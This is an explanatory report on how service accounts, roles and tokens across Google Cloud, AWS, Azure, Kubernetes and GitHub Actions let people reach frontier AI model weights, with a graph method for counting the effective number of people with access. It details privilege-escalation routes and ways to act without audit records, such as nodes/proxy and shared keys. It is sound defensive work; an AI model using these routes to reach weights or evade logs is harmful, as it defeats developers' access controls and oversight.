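# Machine identities that can read frontier AI model weights, and the people behind them

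## How software comes to hold credentials for model weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the finished model responds to an input. A frontier model is one at or near the best of its time, and its weights can fill terabytes of storage. Whoever copies them can run the model without its developer. RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed more than 30 security and AI experts about protecting weights and counted only two other things a thief would need: computing power and the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights (RAND, 2024).

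Developers restrict who may read the weights, but software does nearly all of the reading. Training jobs, copying jobs, tests and servers load the weights repeatedly, and each must prove that it is authorized. An account or credential used by software rather than by a person is called a machine identity, or a "non-human identity" in the security industry.

### Accounts, permissions and tokens

A storage system makes two checks before it releases a file. It first authenticates the request to establish which account sent it. It then looks up what that account is permitted to do, such as read one storage location or write to another.

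Employees authenticate with a password and usually a second factor. At the second of RAND's five security levels, staff who handle weights confirm their identity with a physical security key, and may have to do so again after as little as 60 seconds. A program that runs unattended overnight has nobody to touch the key, so it runs under a service account, a machine identity with its own name and permissions.

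Service accounts are also much easier to create than employee accounts. Kubernetes is a widely used orchestrator, which is software that starts, places and restarts programs across many machines. According to its documentation page *Managing Service Accounts*, an employee's account typically comes from a corporate database, and creating one takes special privileges and a business process. Users of a cluster, however, can create a service account on demand for a single task. This improves security because an account for one task needs fewer permissions than a shared one, but it also means service accounts can multiply without the personnel department knowing.

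A program authenticates by presenting a credential. Some credentials are secrets, strings that must stay hidden, such as passwords or private cryptographic keys. Others are tokens, which grant access to whoever presents them, often for a limited time. A program commonly uses a long-lived secret to obtain a short-lived token, which it then presents to the storage system. Google Cloud warns that nothing ties its access tokens to the program that first received them. Another program or a thief with a copy of the token can use it in the same way.

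### The life of a checkpoint

A large training run spreads the model over thousands of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. Machines fail during such a run, so the training job regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights, usually together with whatever else the job needs to restart. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that an older system at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, took about 200 seconds on average to save one checkpoint of a 175-billion-parameter model from 4,096 accelerators. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that each save at first halted training for about 60 seconds. Moving the writing to background processes cut the pause to between six and eight seconds, and further changes reduced it again.

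During training, the machine identity is the job's service account. It needs permission to read checkpoints as well as write them, because a job that crashes resumes from its last checkpoint. A run that takes weeks outlasts any short-lived token, so either the platform keeps issuing new tokens to the job or the job holds a secret that does not expire.

Next, a copying job moves the checkpoint to other storage. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a small project to train a Tamil language model, describes a program on a separate machine that pulled the newest complete checkpoint off the rented training machine about every two hours. A second process archived a copy every 10,000 training steps. The copier missed the logs, so the team copied those by hand during the run. When the run ended, the final checkpoint reached the copier's machine at 07:48. By 07:51 the rented machine was gone from the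 provider's list, and the archive had its copy at 08:02. From then on, access to those copies depended on who could log in to the copier's machine or the archive, regardless of the rules that had applied where the model was trained.

ByteDance used to run separate jobs that downloaded a checkpoint, rearranged it for a different number of accelerators and uploaded the result as a new checkpoint. On average this took about ten minutes before an evaluation and 31 minutes before training could resume. Such a job needs permission to read the source and write to the destination. Each upload also leaves another copy of the weights, which needs its own access rules or must be covered by existing ones.

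An evaluation job then loads the checkpoint on its own machines and runs tests. The platform triggers many of these jobs automatically while training continues. Wan and colleagues counted how often jobs at ByteDance needed a checkpoint in a new arrangement over six months: 1,870 times to resume pre-training, 13,080 times to move a model from one training stage to the next, and 19,844 times for evaluation. That is about 190 loads a day, roughly 95 percent of them for something other than resuming pre-training. The figures exclude loads that needed no rearranging, so the total number of reads was higher. They also combine text, image and video models of different sizes, so they are not the count for one frontier model. Even so, a person who approved each load individually would have time for little else and would soon be approving them without real review.

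Some transfers of weights involve no stored file. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a training program adjusts the weights according to how the attempts score. Separate programs called inference engines run the model to generate the attempts, and they need the new weights after each adjustment. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a system in which the trainer sends about 260 gigabytes to six engines after every step, taking about 0.7 seconds to reach each receiving machine. The weights pass directly from one program's memory to the others', so who receives them depends on control over the trainer and the engines rather than on storage permissions.

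After the developer chooses a version for release, a build pipeline typically marks it. A build pipeline, also called CI/CD, is the automated system that tests, packages and deploys code. It may copy the chosen checkpoint into release storage, which requires the pipeline's service account to read the weights. Or it may only write the checkpoint's location and a digital fingerprint into a configuration file, without opening the weights.

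A pipeline that does not open the weights itself still matters, because it often holds credentials for starting the programs that do. Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* lists logging in to a cluster from a pipeline as an ordinary use of a service account. According to OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI restricts who can create, access or trigger its infrastructure pipelines to protect the secrets those pipelines can access.

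Finally, the orchestrator starts the servers that answer users. Someone, or more often a pipeline, submits a description of the program to run, and the description can name a service account. If it doesn't, the program gets a default account, which has almost no permissions until somebody adds them. Kubernetes places a token for the account where the program can read it, and this token identifies the program inside the cluster. To fetch weights from a cloud provider's storage, the program also needs an identity that the provider accepts, which administrators can arrange by setting up trust between the cluster and the provider.

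The server may never read the original checkpoint. *FlashBoot* (2026) describes a method for starting large models quickly, in which a preparatory job loads the checkpoint once, in the layout the servers will use, and writes the rearranged weights to disk. Each later start copies those weights straight onto accelerators or clones them from another machine. Only the preparatory job needs to read the original, and it may run under a different service account from the servers. In that case, a list of accounts that can read the original checkpoint would miss the servers' accounts, even though the rearranged weights are just as useful to a thief.

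### Credentials that expire and credentials that do not

The same program can authenticate with a token that lasts an hour or a key that works for years, depending on how its developers set it up. AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM* describes credentials that Amazon's cloud generates on request and stops accepting once they expire. According to Google Cloud's *Token types*, nobody can revoke a service account's access token before it expires, so a stolen one works until then.

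| Credential | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| AWS temporary credential | A few minutes to several hours |
| Google Cloud access token | One hour by default |
| Google Cloud service account key | No expiry by default |
| Kubernetes token for a running program | One hour by default, with automatic renewal; ends when an operator or the system deletes the program |
| Kubernetes token created by hand for long-term use | No expiry |

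Google Cloud recommends short-lived credentials and advises customers to avoid service account keys where they can. Where a key is unavoidable, it advises against setting an expiry date for production systems or for build pipelines that need permanent access, because an expired key could cause an outage. It recommends replacing these keys on a schedule instead. These systems and pipelines are therefore places to look for credentials that still work after the people who created them have left.

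A short lifetime mainly limits what a thief can do with a copied token. It protects much less against a person who controls the program itself, because the platform keeps issuing that program new tokens. Over a 60-day training run, hourly tokens would be replaced about 1,400 times, and anyone able to change the job's code could use each one in turn.

### Owner, controller and credential holder

Suppose that a developer creates a service account called eval-reader, which can read every checkpoint and is used to run the evaluation job. The company's records may list the head of the evaluation team as its owner so that a security team knows whom to call, but being listed doesn't let that person read anything. Google Cloud advises customers to think of a service account as part of a machine or application, because it isn't associated with any particular employee, and suggests noting a contact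 person in the account's description field. If that person leaves, the company suspends their own account, but the service account keeps working and its description still names them.

The controller is someone who can change what runs under eval-reader. An engineer who edits the evaluation script is one example, and an administrator who can log in to the machine is another. Neither needs permission to read a checkpoint personally. Google Cloud gives this as a known route to excess privilege: a user who can modify a pipeline or a machine with an attached service account may be able to use that account's permissions, even without permission to impersonate it. (Impersonation here means acting with a machine identity's permissions, whether by borrowing its credential or by running code under its name. Google's phrase covers only the borrowing.)

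A credential holder can obtain the token or key and use it elsewhere, without using or changing the evaluation script. This might be an administrator who can issue tokens for eval-reader, or an employee who can open the store where the team keeps a long-lived key. The exact permissions differ between platforms. A credential holder can also be another machine identity. Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* notes that one service account can authenticate as another. Each of those accounts may have its own controllers, so tracing eval-reader back to people can involve several machine identities.

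In a small team, one engineer may be the owner, controller and credential holder. In a large company, these roles can easily fall to different departments, and actions taken in each role leave different records. When somebody borrows a service account using a short-lived token, most Google Cloud services record both the service account and the identity that created the token. When somebody changes the evaluation script, the storage log shows eval-reader reading a checkpoint, as it does every day. The code's history can show who made the change, if the company keeps and reviews that history.

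### What a number of people leaves out

Security guidance for weights sets limits on the number of people with access. At RAND's third security level, which is meant to withstand criminal groups and disloyal employees, 100 people could run arbitrary code against the weights on a system that restricts how much data can leave, 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 could make copies. Some experts RAND consulted insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a large cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

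RAND's security levels cover software as well as people. At the second level, RAND already asks security teams to track which services, roles and processes have access to which resources, alongside individuals and devices. It also classes work on code that can access the weights as a "sensitive interaction", as it does reading them directly. At the third level, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. This affects any count of the people who can reach the weights, because an engineer who needs a colleague's approval cannot do so alone by editing a script.

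A direct reader is any person or machine identity whose own permissions allow it to read the weights. The named headcount is the number of direct readers who are people. A control path is a chain of permissions that lets a person make a direct reader act for them, as the engineer could with eval-reader. The effective human count is the number of people who can reach the weights on their own, either directly or through a control path.

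A developer might give 20 employees personal permission to read its checkpoints, and give the machine identity eval-reader the same permission. Suppose 60 engineers can each change the evaluation script that runs as eval-reader without a second approval. The named headcount is 20, but the effective human count is 80 if none of the engineers is among the 20 and there are no other paths. Requiring a second approval for the script would bring the effective count back to 20 without changing anyone's permission to read a file. When a developer states that N people can access its weights, that number may therefore leave out people who could reach them through the software that reads them.

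## Who can act as a machine identity on cloud, cluster and build platforms

Editing eval-reader's script gives engineers one control path to the checkpoints. Cloud, cluster and build platforms also have permissions that let people use a machine identity in other ways, and few of these permissions mention reading data. For example, permission to start a program on a Kubernetes cluster can be enough to read a checkpoint if the program can run as the right service account. To find the people behind eval-reader, a security team has to look for such permissions on every platform the company uses.

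### Google Cloud: attaching an account or creating its tokens

A person with Google Cloud's Service Account User role can attach a service account to a machine or job. According to Google Cloud's *Roles for service account authentication*, this requires permission to create the machine or job and the actAs permission on the service account. Code on the machine can then get credentials for the account. An engineer with both permissions could start a new machine as eval-reader and use it to read a checkpoint, even if a strict review process protects the evaluation script.

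The Service Account Token Creator role lets a person create short-lived tokens for the account and use them directly, including from a program outside Google's cloud. The Service Account User role doesn't allow this. A rule that two people must approve every new job would therefore restrict someone who can only attach eval-reader to a job, but not someone who can create tokens for the account.

Google Cloud warns that anyone who can sign data as a service account can also get access tokens for it, so a search for the getAccessToken permission would miss those people. The search could also miss the first account in a chain of service accounts. If account A has a delegation permission on account B, and B can create tokens for account C, then A can get a token for C without any permission on C itself.

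Anyone who can create a key for a service account can act as that account for as long as the key works. The roles that allow this include Editor, which covers most of what a project contains. Programs use a default service account when nobody has chosen another, and Google Cloud automatically grants Editor to these default accounts unless the customer turns this off. If eval-reader belongs to a project whose default account has Editor, a program running under that account could create a key for eval-reader, and so could the people who control the program.

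Administrators decide who gets these roles. Google Cloud's *Manage access to service accounts* lists the permission to set a service account's access policy, and anyone who has that permission on eval-reader can add themselves to its policy.

Google Cloud lists several services that used to let people attach service accounts without actAs. On its service for Apache Airflow, which runs scheduled workflows, a user could attach any service account in the project to a new environment. Google now requires actAs, but the old behaviour continues in organisations where some users can deploy these services and lack actAs, until an administrator switches it off. In such an organisation, a list of everyone with actAs on eval-reader could omit people who can attach that account.

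### Amazon: passing a role and trusting a caller

Amazon's cloud relies mainly on roles. A role is an identity with its own permissions. A person or program that "assumes" a role receives temporary credentials for a session. A role that software uses is a machine identity, like a Google Cloud service account.

Every role has a trust policy, which defines who may assume it, and usually a permissions policy, which defines what it may do. When a role is for programs on Amazon's virtual machines, the trust policy names the virtual machine service, EC2, but not the employees who can start a machine with that role. Those employees need a separate permission, PassRole, which lets them hand a role to a service.

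AWS illustrates the risk with a user, Alice, who has no permission to use S3, Amazon's storage service. If Alice can pass a role with S3 permissions to a service that runs jobs, the service can use S3 on her behalf. AWS advises administrators to limit PassRole, the permission to pass a role, to particular roles. In a separate post, AWS warns against granting PassRole with a wildcard instead of a role name, because the holder could then pass any role.

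For most services, a user passes the role once, during setup, and the service assumes it again each time the job needs it. Taking the PassRole permission away from the user later would stop them from setting up new jobs, but the old job would keep its role, and the user might still be able to change its code. Reviewers who checked only current PassRole permissions would miss this user.

A trust policy can also name another AWS account, which may belong to a different department or company. AWS's *Easily control the naming of individual IAM role sessions* describes a role for sharing pricing data with a marketing department that has its own account. The role's trust policy names the whole marketing account, and that account's administrator decides which of its users may assume the role. More people can therefore gain access to the pricing data without any change to the role. The same would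 be true of a role that can read checkpoints if its trust policy named a research partner's account. Anyone who can rewrite the trust policy can also add new callers, including themselves.

### Microsoft Azure: application owners and shared machine identities

Owning an application in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system, is enough to act as it. Microsoft's *Design and implement app management roles* warns that owners can add a credential to the application and use it to gain the application's permissions, which may exceed their own. Holders of a built-in administrator role can do the same. An owner can also be another application's account, so finding the people involved may require tracing that account's owners too.

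Azure, Microsoft's cloud, also offers managed identities, which supply credentials to code on a machine or service so that developers don't have to store any. Anyone who can run code there can use the identity. Microsoft's *Managed identity best practice recommendations* describes a user who can't access a storage account but can run code in a workflow application whose identity can. The user can read and write the stored data through that application. A user who has permission to assign the identity can also attach it to a different machine or service and use it from there.

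Several machines can share one managed identity. Microsoft recommends this for machines that do the same work, and notes that companies with an approval process for new identities will need fewer approvals. But the approval covers creating the identity and may not cover each machine that later receives it. Each added machine can have its own administrators, all of whom can act as the shared identity.

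Azure caches a managed identity's tokens for around 24 hours, so if an administrator removes the identity from a group that can read checkpoints, it may keep that access for several hours. Where this delay is unacceptable, Microsoft recommends giving permissions to the identity directly rather than through a group.

### Kubernetes: starting a program in a namespace

A namespace is a named division of a Kubernetes cluster, and a company might have one for each team or project. Someone who submits the description of a program can name any service account in the program's namespace, because Kubernetes has no built-in equivalent of actAs or PassRole to check whether that person may use the account. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* says that permission to create workloads "implicitly grants the API access levels of any service account in that namespace." The program can also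 load passwords and keys that the namespace stores as Secrets.

If eval-reader shares a namespace with the researchers' experiments, every researcher who can start an experiment can run it as eval-reader. The Kubernetes documentation recommends separate namespaces for workloads that need different levels of trust, and describes boundaries within a namespace as weak. Moving eval-reader to its own namespace could therefore stop more people from acting as it than revoking researchers' personal access to checkpoints would.

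Access to a cluster can also give access to the cloud. Google Cloud has a role that lets programs on its Kubernetes service impersonate a Google service account. A researcher might start a program under a cluster account that can impersonate a cloud account with read access to the checkpoints. The researcher needs no permission of their own in Google Cloud. An auditor who looked only at the cloud's settings would find the cluster account but not the researcher who can use it.

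Other Kubernetes permissions allow a person to act as a service account without starting a program in its namespace:

- A person who can create token requests for a service account can issue new tokens for it.
- A person who can list Secrets can read their contents, even without permission to open each one.
- A person with the "impersonate" permission can send requests to the cluster as another user or service account.
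- A person who can run privileged programs may gain control of the underlying machine, and from there reach other programs on it.

Members of the built-in group system:masters bypass all permission checks. An administrator cannot restrict them by removing their roles, because their access doesn't come from roles.

Kubernetes' *User Impersonation* describes a feature, in beta and on by default in version 1.36, that can limit an impersonator to particular actions, such as listing the programs in one namespace. If a request fails this narrower check, Kubernetes falls back to checking for the older, broader impersonation permission, so clusters gain little from the feature until administrators revoke that permission.

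### GitHub Actions: the branch a cloud provider trusts

GitHub Actions is a build pipeline that runs workflows, which are automated sequences of jobs defined in files stored with a company's code. A job that needs cloud access can authenticate with a stored key or with OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one service confirm an identity to another. With OpenID Connect, GitHub issues a signed token that describes the job, and the cloud provider gives the job temporary access if the token meets conditions the customer has set.

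GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* lists the standard statements in the token, including its issuer, intended audience and subject. By default, GitHub builds the subject from details such as the organisation, the repository (the store for one project's code), and the branch or environment. A branch is a separate line of changes to the code, and an environment is a named deployment target such as "production". In GitHub's example, a job on the branch `demo-branch` has the subject `repo:octo-org/octo-repo:ref:refs/heads/demo-branch`.

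The condition in the cloud determines who can use the access:

- If it names one branch, the people who matter are those who can get a change onto that branch.
- If it accepts any branch in the repository, anyone who can push a new branch with a workflow in it may qualify.
- If it names only the organisation, workflows in all of the organisation's repositories can use the access, including old projects that nobody has reviewed for years.

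When a job refers to an environment, the default subject in its GitHub token contains the environment's name instead of the branch's. A cloud condition that accepts only "production" therefore doesn't restrict the branch by itself. The company has to use GitHub's settings to control who can deploy to production, or add another condition in the cloud. The token also identifies any shared workflow that the job calls, so the company can accept only jobs that run through a workflow its security team maintains.

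With all of these conditions, the cloud's settings describe the trusted job but don't name the people who control it. Those people are listed in GitHub, as the users who can push to a branch, approve a change or edit the branch's protection rules. A developer that lets a build pipeline read its weights has to include them in any review of access.

### Five ways to gain permissions on Amazon's cloud

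The permissions above come from warnings and examples spread across many pages of documentation. In *TAC* (2023), Hu, Khurshid and their colleagues searched more systematically, reviewing more than 14,000 AWS operations for those that could pass permissions from one entity (a user, group, role or service) to another. They grouped the results into 219 templates, each consisting of a type of giver, a type of receiver and the operations that connect them, and sorted the templates into five categories.

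| Category | How an entity gains permissions | Example | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission request | It asks the access system to grant more permissions | A user attaches a new policy to their own account | 15 |
| Permission delegation | It uses another entity as a go-between to have permissions granted | A user updates a deployment service's template, and the service gives a function a different role | 149 |
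| Permission inheritance | It forms a link to an entity that already has the permissions | A user joins a group | 6 |
| Code execution | It runs code under another entity's identity | A user changes the code of a function | 42 |
| Credential takeover | It creates or resets another entity's credentials | A user creates an access key for someone else's account | 7 |

The controller of eval-reader uses code execution, and credential takeover creates a new credential holder. Delegation accounts for 149 of the 219 templates, or 68 percent. It is also the easiest category to overlook, because the person sends the request to a deployment or automation service that has no obvious connection to the data. These figures count the kinds of route Amazon's design allows and don't measure how often each kind occurs in a particular company's account, where the six inheritance templates could easily involve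 more people than all the others combined.

Hu and Khurshid also compared four existing approaches to finding such routes and concluded that none fully covered even one category. One, PMapper, missed delegation, code execution and credential takeover entirely. Hu and Khurshid were presenting a competing tool, so they had a reason to emphasise these gaps, but the missing categories are specific enough for others to check. Even if one of these tools finds no route to a role, someone else may still be able to reach it.

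Their running example is a model of the 2019 breach at Capital One, a US bank, which exposed more than 100 million customer records. In the model, the attacker controls a machine whose role cannot read the stored data but can assume a second role that can. A list of roles that can read the data directly would contain only the second role, so nobody checking the list would have a reason to ask who controlled the machine.

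### The confused deputy

A person without any of these permissions may also reach the weights by sending a request that causes a program to misuse its own permissions. Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* describes a case of this at Tymshare, a computer time-sharing company where he had worked. Customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in the directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held the company's billing records. When one customer named the billing file, the compiler overwrote the records.

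The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. The compiler had this permission so it could record statistics, but used it to carry out the customer's instruction. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* defines the term similarly, as a case where someone without permission for an action gets a more privileged entity to perform it.

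A checkpoint conversion service could easily become a confused deputy. Suppose a developer's service can read every checkpoint and rearranges them for any researcher who submits a source and a destination. If it doesn't check whether the researcher may read the source, any researcher can make it copy a restricted checkpoint into their own folder without impersonating the service or changing its code. A search for the permissions described above would not find these researchers, so the security team has to read the service's code or test how it responds to such requests.

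PassRole and actAs help keep cloud platforms from becoming confused deputies. Before a service starts a job under a privileged identity, the platform checks that the person asking may use that identity. Companies can build the same check into their own systems. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes a gateway between AI assistants and a company's internal tools, which communicate through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard way for language models to call other software. Some of the tools run under service accounts. When an employee asks for one of these tools, the gateway attaches the service account's credential to the request only after checking that the employee may use that account. Kumar and colleagues think most naive designs fail at this step.

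### What the logs can attribute to a person

Suppose the storage log shows that the eval-reader account read a checkpoint at 3 a.m. How much the security team can learn about who caused the read depends on how that person used the account.

An engineer who created a short-lived token on Google Cloud leaves the clearest trail, because most log entries there show both the engineer and eval-reader. According to Google Cloud's *Example logs for service accounts*, the engineer appears in a separate delegation field. The logs show the token's creation only if the customer has turned on Data Access logs, an optional category. Google Cloud's *Example logs for Workload Identity Federation* says customers must also turn on these logs to get a full record of programs outside Google's cloud exchanging another provider's token for access.

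If the engineer instead attaches eval-reader to a new machine, Google Cloud records under the engineer's name both the use of actAs and the creation of the machine. Code on the machine then makes requests as eval-reader, so the 3 a.m. entry may not include anyone's name. The team has to work out which machine made the request and who created it, possibly months earlier. They might still have the wrong person, because a colleague may have since logged in to the machine and run something else.

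A service account key makes it harder to tell who made a request. The log entry for the request includes the service account and the key, and an earlier entry includes the person who created the key, but neither shows who used it. If ten people have copied the key from a shared folder, their requests are all logged under the same service account and key. Security teams can sometimes narrow down who used it with other evidence, such as network addresses.

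Google Cloud also acknowledges that it can be hard to tell whom a service agent was acting for. A service agent is an account that one of Google's own services uses to do work for a customer. Some of these agents now record the job's number and who created the job in their log entries, but others do not.

#### Session names and source identity on Amazon's cloud

CloudTrail, the AWS log, records a session name whenever a caller assumes a role. With the most common method, the caller chooses the name, so it is only as reliable as the caller unless the role's trust policy restricts it. AWS shows how an administrator can require the name to match the caller's user name, for example. For a program on an EC2 virtual machine, AWS sets the session name to the machine's identifier, so the log shows which machine acted but not who was using it.

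A session name that identifies a person can also be replaced when that person moves from one role to another. In AWS's example, an employee called John assumes the marketing role under his own user name. He then uses it to assume an analyst role, whose trust policy requires a session name that states his purpose, such as "marketing-campaign". Log entries for his work as an analyst show that name instead of his. To trace the work to John, an investigator would have to find the earlier entry and connect the two.

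In April 2021, Amazon added a field called source identity to deal with this. AWS (2021) announced that administrators would no longer need to piece together several log entries, potentially from different accounts, to identify the person responsible. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* explains that the value can't be changed during a session and carries over when one role assumes another. If John's first session had the source identity "John", his session as an analyst would have it too.

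Administrators have to configure the source identity field, and Amazon doesn't verify that its value is a real person's name. An employee who can choose the value could enter a colleague's name, so AWS tells customers to control where it comes from. A company can take it from its employee login system, for example. CloudTrail also doesn't record the source identity when an Amazon service carries out an action on an employee's behalf, so it can be missing from the logs of the automated jobs that read most checkpoints.

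Other fields fill part of that gap. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* lists a field that names the Amazon service that made a request and another that can identify the function or other resource whose credentials the request used. An investigator can use these to narrow the search to one program. For applications that employees use directly, AWS's *Identity-enhanced IAM role sessions* describes sessions in which CloudTrail logs the employee's ID with every action the role takes.

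PassRole produces no log entry, because it is a permission that Amazon checks during other operations. To find out who gave a role to a job, investigators have to look for the entry logged when the job was created or modified. Google Cloud, by contrast, logs the use of actAs in a separate entry.

#### Delegation records and unattended jobs

When somebody uses Kubernetes' impersonation feature, the audit entry lists both the account that made the request and the account it impersonated. However, the Kubernetes project warns that a permission called nodes/proxy lets its holder run commands inside other programs on a machine while bypassing audit logging. A person who used it to enter the evaluation job could read a checkpoint as eval-reader. The storage log would show an ordinary read, and the cluster's audit log would have no entry for the command.

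If machines on Azure share a managed identity, the logs may not even show which machine carried out an action. Microsoft recommends giving each machine its own identity if the company needs that record. This conflicts with the advice to share identities for easier administration, so a company that stores weights on Azure has to choose between the two.

AI agents have made records of this kind more urgent, because an agent may act for one employee at 10:00 and another at 10:01. Kumar and colleagues use a standard form of token exchange. The agent exchanges the employee's token for one that names both the employee and the agent, so the audit log can show both. For a nightly job with no employee present, their gateway uses only a service account and records no human identity.

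That last case covers much of the traffic in model weights. A training job that resumes after a crash, or an evaluation that starts when a new checkpoint appears, runs without a request from any particular person. A delegation record can preserve the name of someone who asked for access, but there is no name to preserve when the request came from a schedule. It also doesn't record who wrote the code. GitHub's tokens include an "actor", the personal account that started the workflow run. If one engineer adds a line to the evaluation workflow and a colleague later starts it, the token names the colleague.

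## Counting the people behind a machine identity

The storage system's settings show who has personal permission to read a checkpoint, but finding the people who can act as eval-reader requires searching several platforms, and the same engineer may appear on all of them. A security team can combine the results in a graph, where points represent people, machine identities and the weights, and arrows connect them. An arrow runs from an engineer to eval-reader if the engineer can control it, and from eval-reader to the weights because it can read them. Anyone with a path of arrows leading to the weights can reach them.

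Researchers drew graphs like this long before companies trained large models in the cloud. In *Privilege Graph*, Dacier and Deswarte looked for a path in the graph to determine whether a user could gain a privilege. In one example from the Unix operating system, the graphical desktop runs a file of start-up commands from each user's home directory. A beginner who finds this file hard to write may link to an expert colleague's file instead. The expert can then add a command to it and gain most of the beginner's privileges. A graph of this system needs an arrow from the expert to the beginner, even though the beginner never gave the expert permission to open anything.

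### From arrows to a count

The team starts at the weights and works backwards:

1. Find every stored copy of the weights that would be useful to a thief, and draw an arrow to it from each person and machine identity with permission to read it.
2. For each machine identity found so far, draw an arrow from every person, group or other machine identity that can control it.
3. Repeat step 2 for any new groups and machine identities until no more turn up.
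4. Count the people, each of them once.

The copies in step 1 include rearranged versions of the weights that only the servers load. In step 2, control means any way of acting as a machine identity, such as changing its code, attaching it to a new job or creating tokens for it. An administrator who can grant themselves access also gets an arrow, even if they have never used that power.

Accounts and people don't match one to one. An engineer with three accounts counts as one person, and an account with a shared password counts as everyone who knows it.

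Step 4 gives the effective human count. The hidden share is the fraction of it that the named headcount leaves out:

hidden share = 1 − (named headcount ÷ effective human count)

In the earlier eval-reader example, 20 employees could read the checkpoints personally and another 60 could edit the script, so the hidden share was 1 − (20 ÷ 80), or 75 percent. If nobody except those 20 had been able to control eval-reader, the hidden share would have been zero.

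### A worked example

Suppose that eight people and five machine identities can read a developer's weights directly. The machine identities are a training job, a copier, a serving system, an evaluation runner and a deployer, which releases new versions.

Six people control the training job, all of them among the eight who have personal permission to read the weights. Four control the copier, and two of them are new, meaning they don't have that permission. Ten control the serving system, eight of them new, and 60 control the evaluation runner, 54 of them new. Three further administrators can grant themselves access. No new person is in more than one of these groups. The deployer acts only on changes that two people have approved, so nobody can use it alone to gain access.

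The effective human count is 8 + 2 + 8 + 54 + 3 = 75, and the hidden share is 1 − (8 ÷ 75), or about 89 percent. Adding the groups without removing overlaps would give 91, because the original eight hold 16 of the places in the groups that control the machine identities.

Only five of the 13 direct readers are machine identities, but 64 of the 67 hidden people reach the weights through them. The number of machine identities is a poor guide to how many people they add, because one of them, the evaluation runner, adds 54 people, while another, the training job, adds none.

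The team can also use the graph to test a change before making it. The table gives the effective human count if the team removes one route to the weights and leaves the others unchanged.

| Route | People who can use it | New people | Effective count without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal permission to read | 8 | – | 73 to 75 |
| Training job | 6 | 0 | 75 |
| Copier | 4 | 2 | 73 |
| Serving system | 10 | 8 | 67 |
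| Evaluation runner | 60 | 54 | 21 |
| Administrators' power to grant access | 3 | 3 | 72 |

If the developer removes the evaluation runner's permission to read the weights, the effective count falls from 75 to 21. The named headcount stays at eight, so an outsider who knew only that figure could not tell that anything had improved. The developer could still run most evaluations by having the runner send its test questions to the serving system and collect the answers. Tests of the model's internal workings need the weights, but a separate job with fewer controllers could run those.

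The developer might instead revoke all eight people's personal permission. The named headcount would fall to zero, which would look good in a public statement. But six of the eight control the training job and could still reach the weights through it, so at most two people would lose access. The hidden share would rise to 100 percent even though access had become slightly tighter, so it is useful only alongside the effective count.

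The reductions in the table are correct only if no new person appears twice. If the eight new people who control the serving system were also among the 54 at the evaluation runner, the original effective count would be 67. Removing the runner's permission would still leave 21, because those eight would keep their route through the serving system. The team has to search the graph again after each proposed change instead of subtracting one group from the total.

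### People who need a colleague

The deployer runs any change that two of the developer's 200 committers approve. A committer is someone who may add changes to the code. The 200 include all 75 people in the effective count. The other 125 can't reach the weights alone, but any two of them can together.

If one committer's approval were enough, the effective count would be 200 and the hidden share 96 percent. Counting the 125 people who need one colleague's approval as having no access would also be wrong, because two colleagues can collude or a thief can take over two accounts. The developer should therefore report these 125 separately from the 75 people who can reach the weights alone.

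Counting pairs gives a more confusing figure, because it can rise when access gets harder. The 200 committers form 19,900 possible pairs, of which 12,150 contain at least one person who doesn't need the other. That leaves 7,750 pairs in which both people need each other. After the evaluation runner loses its permission, 54 committers who used to need nobody also need a colleague. This brings the total who need one to 179 and roughly doubles the number of such pairs, to 15,931.

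An ordinary arrow joins only two points, so it can't represent a rule that requires two people, but a link in a hypergraph can because it may join three or more. For example, one link could join the deployer to two committers. *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (2025) uses hypergraphs for a related purpose, with each link connecting a category of user, a category of resource and the policy that applies to them.

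The team also has to check that the two committers are different people. If some of the 200 are machine identities, an engineer who controls one of them could supply both approvals and would belong in the effective count.

### Graphs of real organisations

A real company's graph is large enough to need software. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) analysed the graph of a large organisation's Windows network, using 8.5 days of data from March 2007. The points were 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 security groups. As in the method above, an arrow meant that one point could control another. For example, a machine could control an account that had logged in to it, and an account could control a machine it administered. There were about 4.5 million arrows, and a count that skipped group membership would have missed more than four-fifths of them.

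Dunagan and his colleagues followed the arrows forwards to see how far an intruder could spread from one machine. They picked 1,000 machines at random and found that 981 of them led to more than 1,000 others. Their software then proposed permissions or logins to remove, and over ten rounds they accepted the removals they thought would not stop anyone from working. In the resulting graph, 41 of 1,000 machines led to more than 1,000 others.

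The first round brought the largest reduction, from 981 to 453. It consisted of removing administrator rights from nine large groups and changing 69 automated scripts. These scripts logged in to many machines under powerful accounts, so an intruder on any one of the machines could have taken over an account that administered all the others. The evaluation runner in the worked example is similar because a single permission accounts for most of the exposure.

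Simple rules for choosing what to remove did much worse. In one test, Dunagan and colleagues ranked groups by multiplying their number of members by the number of machines they administered. They ranked accounts in a similar way and restricted the highest-ranked accounts to logging in to one machine each. With both sets of changes, more than 240 of 1,000 machines still led to over 1,000 others. A permission's importance depends on its place in the whole graph, which can't be judged from the permission's size.

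All of these reductions are calculations on one organisation's graph. They measure how many machines an intruder could reach, not how many people can reach one set of files. They still suggest that a team can search a graph of this size and find the few arrows that matter most. The ten rounds took less than three hours, including the time people spent reviewing the proposals.

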